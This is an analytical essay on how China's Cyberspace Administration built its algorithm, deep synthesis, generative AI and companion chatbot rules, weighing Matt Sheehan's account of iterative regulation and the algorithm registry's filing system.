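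Sheehan also writes that the 2019 rules were "ultimately deemed insufficient", but he infers this from the later regulations and cites no document in which the CAC said so. Those regulations did not legally replace the content provisions. The final text that DigiChina translated has no clause repealing them, and its Article 9 requires companies to handle negative information under the rules on governing the content ecosystem. Sheehan's general description of Chinese practice, in which a new rule "clarifies, tweaks, or adds to" an old one, is more accurate here than saying the rules were replaced. The word "crude" is fair to the clause on user choice, but it suits the clauses on front pages and hot searches less well, because the CAC kept most of their wording.

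### From the pandemic to the 2021 draft

COVID-19 spread through Wuhan about a month after Zhuang Rongwen signed the content provisions, and the upheaval slowed work on further rules in the first half of 2020. In December the Party's Central Committee issued the outline that appears in DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020). Item 22 calls for management rules on "algorithmic recommendations, deep fakes and other such new technology applications". It also covers live-streaming, a personal information law, the protection of minors online and a revision of the basic regulation on internet information services.

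Sheehan sees the mention of the two technologies as a success for the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship", meaning that the CAC had made itself the regulator for both and then won the leadership's attention for them. This is plausible, but the outline doesn't identify who proposed the wording. It also doesn't show that Party leaders were dissatisfied with the 2019 rules, because its verb, 制定完善 ("draw up and improve"), would suit a new subject as well as one that already has rules.

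The evidence is better for the next step, from the outline to the algorithmic recommendation provisions. In January 2022 the newspaper 齐鲁晚报 (2022) (*Qilu Evening News*) printed the CAC's answers to questions about the provisions. As background, the CAC cited the outline's call for rules on recommendation and deepfakes, then three laws on cybersecurity and data, and guiding opinions on algorithms. It did not list the 2019 content provisions. The list partly justified the new provisions after the fact, since officials prefer to cite the Central Committee over their own earlier work, and the guiding opinions came out three weeks after the draft provisions they supposedly prompted. But it does confirm that the outline gave the CAC its mandate.

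The CAC published the draft on 27 August 2021 and the final version on 31 December. Sheehan says that most of the drafting "happened behind closed doors", but he describes the general process. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. Drafts then circulate among its own bureaus and other ministries before and after public comment. The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have been in charge, though this is inferred from which office received the comments.

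### Delivery riders, monopolies and Tencent's new word

Several parts of the later rules have no source in the 2019 texts, and the best documented of these is the protection of delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long report on riders for Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 per cent of the market. The companies' algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some died. The report, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, caused an uproar. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes.

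In July 2021 seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told delivery platforms not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The CAC's draft a month later included an article on workers. Advisers who helped draft it told Sheehan that the *Renwu* report and the outcry had led to that article. The advisers are anonymous, but they were in a position to know, and the official documents from July support their account. This is the strongest evidence in the 2024 paper, and Sheehan cites no comparable testimony about the 2019 rules.

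Sheehan is less reliable on when the clause protecting workers first appeared. At one point he says it was added between the draft and the final version, but he later correctly places it in the draft. Article 17 of the draft, which Toner and colleagues translated, already required platforms to protect the rights of workers to whom they assign jobs. Article 20 of the final version added specific mentions of pay, rest and holidays.

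Sheehan also says the final version gained a ban on using algorithms for monopoly or unfair competition. He calls this "likely directly attributable" to the market regulator, which signed only the final version. Graham Webster's summary of the changes for DigiChina makes the same link, again with the word "likely". But Article 13 of the CAC's draft already banned "self-preferencing" and "improper competition". The final Article 15 added bans on monopoly, unreasonable restrictions on other internet services, and interference with those services. The market regulator was probably responsible for those additions, but not for the whole idea.

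The rules also came to cover other subjects outside content control. The draft prohibited unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits, and the final version required services to consider the needs of older people and help protect them from fraud.

The term "deep synthesis" (深度合成) came from Tencent's research institute, which proposed it in May 2020 as a replacement for "deepfake". The institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all AI-generated media and unfairly stigmatised the technology. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before then, and the Party's outline still used "deepfakes" seven months later. By January 2022 the new term was in the title of the CAC's draft, which Creemers (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*.

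Sheehan writes that how it got there "remains a mystery". Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up themselves. He suggests that the report may also have backfired by drawing attention to kinds of AI-generated media that regulators had not considered, including text. He allows that regulators might have planned a broad rule anyway, and there are some signs that they did. The audiovisual provisions had already covered "deep learning, virtual reality" and other new technologies, and the August 2021 draft on recommendation applied to algorithms that generate or synthesise content. Tencent's influence on the name is therefore clearer than its influence on the scope.

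### Planned experiment or repeated repair

Sheehan writes that issuing one rule after another, though it can look haphazard, "is often an intentional strategy" that lets regulators see which measures work and then extend them. In 2023 he made the more modest claim that when the government finds a regulation flawed or insufficient, it issues another that "plugs holes or expands the scope", and accepts the confusion this causes for companies.

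The more modest claim fits the 2019 rules better. A "slapdash response" to one app is hard to describe as a planned trial. To learn from an experiment, the CAC would also have needed a way to judge the results, and Sheehan cites no review of how platforms applied either rule. The CAC had little time to learn, too, because the Party called for new rules nine months after the content provisions took effect, and the pandemic had disrupted several of those months.

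In 2022 the CAC kept the 2019 clause about front pages and hot searches and made it compulsory. This could support the idea that the 2019 rules were an experiment, because a regulator might do the same with a measure that had worked. But drafters also reuse old text because it is convenient and other departments have already accepted it.

The CAC had the technical committee at work before it issued either rule, and it later consulted widely on the 2021 draft. Both steps prepared for fuller rules on the same technologies and did not test the 2019 clauses.

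Zhuang, who still heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gave an official version of this history in an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, and the CAC republished the article on 1 December 2026. He wrote that new applications keep appearing, and that governance, which once mainly covered information, now extends to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. In his account the regulator follows the technology, which is closer to repairing rules than to experimenting with them.

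In July 2026 the CAC proposed combining two decades of piecemeal platform rules into one regulation and expanding the existing text from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). The Party's 2020 outline had called for revising the existing basic regulation in the same sentence that called for rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Some of what followed 2020 was therefore planned, even if the 2019 rules were not written as the first stage of that plan.

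## Reused regulatory tools and what regulators learned

The CAC finished the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following April it had drafted the generative AI measures, which covered almost the same technology. In the DigiChina forum that Webster and Toner opened that month, and again in his July 2023 paper, Sheehan used this episode to argue that the CAC had to keep writing new rules because its existing ones were narrow, but that each round made the next one easier.

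Sheehan calls the Chinese approach "vertical" because each regulation targets one application of AI or a group of related ones. The European Union's AI Act is "horizontal" because one law covers most uses of the technology. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 survey, calls the Chinese method a "small-incision" approach. Regulators can tailor a vertical rule's remedies to a specific problem, but the rule quickly becomes outdated when the problem changes. The deep synthesis provisions already covered text, for example, but the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind, and labeling content helps less with a chatbot's errors than with a forged video. The provisions also applied only to services offered over the internet. In the forum, Sheehan compared the resulting series of rules to a game of whack-a-mole.

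He also calls the approach "iterative", because regulators correct or extend one rule by issuing another. In his view, each round gives them regulatory tools they can reuse in the next rule, such as a filing duty, and a better knowledge of the technology and the companies. The evidence that they gained reusable tools is much better than the evidence that they gained knowledge.

### The algorithm registry

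Sheehan's main example is the algorithm registry, which the CAC created through the algorithmic recommendation provisions. Under Article 24, a provider must file if its algorithms have "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people. Many companies were unsure at first whether they had to file, and the early filings ranged from search filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. A provider has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a security self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so some companies have had to make more than five for a single app.

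In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost nothing useful in them. Weibo, for instance, explained its list of hot searches as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by a coefficient for interaction, which an outsider could have guessed. But Sheehan and Du also read the registry's user manual, and its screenshots show that companies give the CAC much more. They must name every dataset they used for training and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload the security report. They apparently don't have to hand over their code, although some observers had assumed they did.

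Some public filings are more informative. Chen and Xu report in *State, Society, and Market* (2025) that Baidu first published its criteria for ranking search results in its filing. The delivery company Meituan stated that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The public cannot check such statements because the supporting documents go only to the CAC.

### Where the registry came from

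The algorithm registry dates from the 2021 rules, and the 2019 content provisions do not require anyone to register an algorithm. The registry's later use is therefore not evidence that regulators reused a tool from 2019.

Its form is much older. China has long required people and companies to register things with the government, from construction projects to the colour of a car. Officials extended the practice to non-commercial websites in the early years of the internet, and in 2019 the CAC opened its own registry for blockchain services.

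The security report has a closer source in the CAC's November 2018 rules on security assessments for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Article 24 uses almost exactly the same phrase to define who must file. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled the security reports on the 2018 rules, and the shared phrase supports his view. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, starts the history a year earlier, with October 2017 rules on new technology in online news services. She sees "path dependence" in the CAC's content requirements, meaning that its earlier choices shaped its later ones.

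The idea of registering algorithms may have come from the legal academic Liu Deliang. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. Liu proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm, because otherwise neither the public nor regulators could tell whether the company had altered its results for money. Sheehan found no earlier public call for an algorithm registry.

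Another possible source for the Chinese registry is New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which was then new. It resembles the public part of the registry, except that it lists the government's algorithms instead of companies'. An expert mentioned the directory to the CAC during the consultations on the recommendation rules. That makes the evidence for New York a little stronger than the evidence for Liu, whose proposal shows only that the idea was in circulation.

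The 2019 content provisions supplied the classes of content and the duty to intervene in what users see. These help determine what a registered algorithm may recommend, but they do not give regulators a way to inspect it. The provisions also cover online content of every kind, so they are not vertical in Sheehan's sense. The CAC could keep its later AI rules narrow partly because these general provisions stayed in force alongside them.

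### Filing or licensing

The CAC wrote the same filing duty into Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions and Article 17 of the generative AI measures. For deep synthesis, it added a separate procedure for companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu has therefore filed its Ernie model twice, once as a service provider for its consumer app and once as a "technical supporter" for its business customers.

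An ordinary filing only creates a record, and the company does not need permission. Sheehan argues that in 2023 officials began treating registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied that the model was safe. Zhang reports a move in the other direction, based on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. She writes that since late 2023 many AI firms have only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices.

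The two disagree less than this suggests, because Zhang also describes the original rule as a licensing requirement and reports that eleven firms received licences on 31 August 2023. She argues that the system soon became easier.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined the dispute in a 2024 article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Between April and June, its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They described two parallel procedures.

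| | Ordinary algorithm filing | Large model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Recommendation systems and many other services | Generative AI open to the public |
| Timing | Within ten working days of launch, under Article 24 | Before launch |
| What the company provides | Details of the algorithm and a security self-assessment | Also its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and accounts for officials to try the model |
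| Official checks | Largely a formality | Repeated tests until the CAC is satisfied |
| Where the result appears | The registry's website | Notices from provincial CAC offices, which the central CAC compiles |

This supports Sheehan's account of public chatbots. It also suggests how Zhang's interviewees could have seen a lighter process, because many products need only the ordinary filing and even the stricter filing goes through local offices. The evidence is limited, however, because Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on whether provincial offices run their own tests, and Sheehan commented on a draft of the article.

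The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but that number doesn't show how hard it is to get approval, because the CAC publishes no refusals and a company that falls short can adjust its model and try again. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr estimated that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models had been registered, but research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

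Regulators introduced the stricter procedure without issuing a new rule. Article 17 of the generative AI measures only refers companies to the existing assessments and filings, and regulators do not officially use the term "large model filing". One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In Sheehan's model, the CAC improves its regulation by issuing further rules, but here it made a large change without changing the text.

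By 2026 the CAC was enforcing the filing duty more actively. According to Legal 500, providers of public generative AI must complete the filing, and where applicable a security assessment, before launch. In April the CAC began a national campaign whose targets included services that had not filed, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, warns that the CAC may take unfiled services down and that app stores must check compliance before they list a product. For a public chatbot, an accepted filing is now close to a licence, although the rules call it a filing. Providers of companion chatbots must also send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office after a major technical change, or when the service reaches a certain size, such as a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

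### Learning, habit and copying

The CAC seems to have started with little technical knowledge. The Wall Street Journal reported that CAC officials at a meeting about algorithms "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du thought the registry would at least show officials what they did not know. But the Journal described a single meeting, and there is no comparable account of a later one from which to judge the officials' progress.

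Sheehan's main evidence that regulators learned is the speed of the 2023 draft, which the CAC published less than five months after ChatGPT came out. After the Party's December 2020 outline, the CAC had taken more than eight months to publish its draft on recommendation algorithms and almost fourteen to publish its draft on deep synthesis. Sheehan attributes the faster pace to the CAC's stock of tools and its growing "bureaucratic muscles".

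Copying would also explain how quickly regulators wrote the draft. By Sheehan's own account, it covered nearly the same outputs as the deep synthesis provisions, with "code" in place of "virtual scenes". The new parts of the draft were the weakest. It required AI output to be "true and accurate", but Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that language models learn patterns in text, not whether it is true. Under the final measures, providers only had to take appropriate steps towards accuracy. The measures also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. Zhang attributes the changes to bargaining in which the agencies that wanted to promote AI prevailed over those that wanted strict control, though officials may have learned from the comments they received.

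Sheehan's 2024 paper contains another reason for doubt. He infers that one CAC bureau drafted the rules on recommendation and deep synthesis and that a different bureau drafted those on generative AI. If so, the second bureau could easily reuse the written tools, but it would not automatically have gained the first drafters' experience.

The draft standard of October 2023 is better evidence. The generative AI measures told companies to uphold "core socialist values" without explaining how to test for them. The standard would have required less than 4 per cent of each training dataset to be objectionable and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable. It would also have limited how often a model could refuse questions on sensitive topics, so that a company could not pass the test with a chatbot that refused everything. This limit shows that the drafters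 understood how developers might respond. The standard came from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes standards bodies as more technically proficient than the officials who write regulations. The knowledge may therefore lie mostly with the committee and its experts, although the CAC had at least learned to rely on them.

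Similar clauses could result from either learning or habit. A regulator that copied its own rules without thinking would produce the same pattern that Creemers traced back to 2014. If regulators learned, later rules should fix faults in earlier ones or drop what had failed.

The regulators' clearest correction was to prepare standards earlier. Companies had to comply with the generative AI measures for months before TC260 told them how to test their models. For the labelling measures, the CAC had the technical standard ready, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. For companion chatbots, TC260 asked for proposals for a standard while the regulation was still a draft. The CAC may also have learned from its workload. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of large model filings and was thinking of requiring the full procedure only for high-risk models. In August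 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs.

Both examples concern problems that arose after 2022. The closest example involving the 2019 content provisions is the fuller clause on user choice in the 2021 rules. It looks like a correction of the earlier clause, but there is no evidence that the earlier clause had failed in practice.

### Anti-addiction rules and other borrowed tools

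Chen and Xu apply Sheehan's phrase "reusable tools" to measures against online game addiction, which China began to develop in 2005, before any of these rules. Officials and companies later adapted the measures to video apps and then to generative AI. The system depends on the national identity card, which dates from 1984 and lets companies check a user's age. In 2021, for example, ByteDance limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, its Chinese video app. Article 10 of the generative AI measures requires providers to keep minors from becoming over-reliant or addicted. The April 2023 draft had extended this protection to all users.

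Singer and Sheehan, by contrast, write that the draft rules on companion chatbots were the first to apply the anti-addiction toolkit to AI. They regard the 2023 clause as a vague call that nobody enforced. They are right if the toolkit means specific measures such as compulsory break reminders and guardian controls. But the algorithmic recommendation provisions had already required companies to develop modes suitable for minors, so the claim holds only for chatbots.

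The CAC adapted the old tools for its chatbot rules. Its draft could have covered almost any chatbot, and Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would impose such strict duties so widely. The final rules exclude customer service bots and learning assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction. The draft also required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Daum had objected that a stranger's sudden appearance in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse. Legal 500's summary of the final rules mentions supportive messages, guidance towards help and calls to emergency contacts, but no human takeover. Here too, the CAC seems to have corrected itself through consultation before issuing a rule, rather than learning from a failed regulation.

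Chen and Xu also mention the 2019 content provisions, but for their list of negative information, which they prefer to call "undesirable". They argue that much of the list reflects what Chinese society finds distasteful more than what the state fears. They also note that the AI company DeepSeek forbids users to generate "vulgar" content, and that tens of millions of people have accepted its terms. Vulgarity is on the 2019 list, though official campaigns against it are at least ten years older. The rule against vulgarity is a continuing content standard and is little evidence of how regulators reuse their tools.

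### The third paper and the national AI law

In his 2024 paper, Sheehan promised a third and final paper on the debates behind the generative AI measures, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared. His article with Singer covers some of the same ground, chiefly the technical standards that followed the measures, but it does not reconstruct the drafting the way the 2024 paper did for the earlier rules. He has therefore documented the generative AI measures less fully than the earlier rules, although they matter most to the argument about what regulators learned.

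His 2023 paper also looked ahead to a national AI law. In June of that year the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, had announced that it would start preparing a draft. Sheehan expected a horizontal law that would build on the vertical rules, just as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had followed years of narrower internet regulations. He thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, though he noted there was no firm deadline. Zhang was more cautious and wrote that drafting and consultation could still be years away.

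By mid-2026 the government had still not published a draft AI law, according to Legal 500. The national legislature had included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Scholars have written model laws, one of which would create a dedicated AI regulator and license high-risk activities, but these have no legal force. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law committed the state to supporting AI and supervising its risks, but did not give companies detailed duties.

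Sheehan had expected reusable tools to make a national law easier to write. They may also have made that law less urgent, because the CAC could apply the existing filing requirement to each new kind of service without waiting for the legislature.
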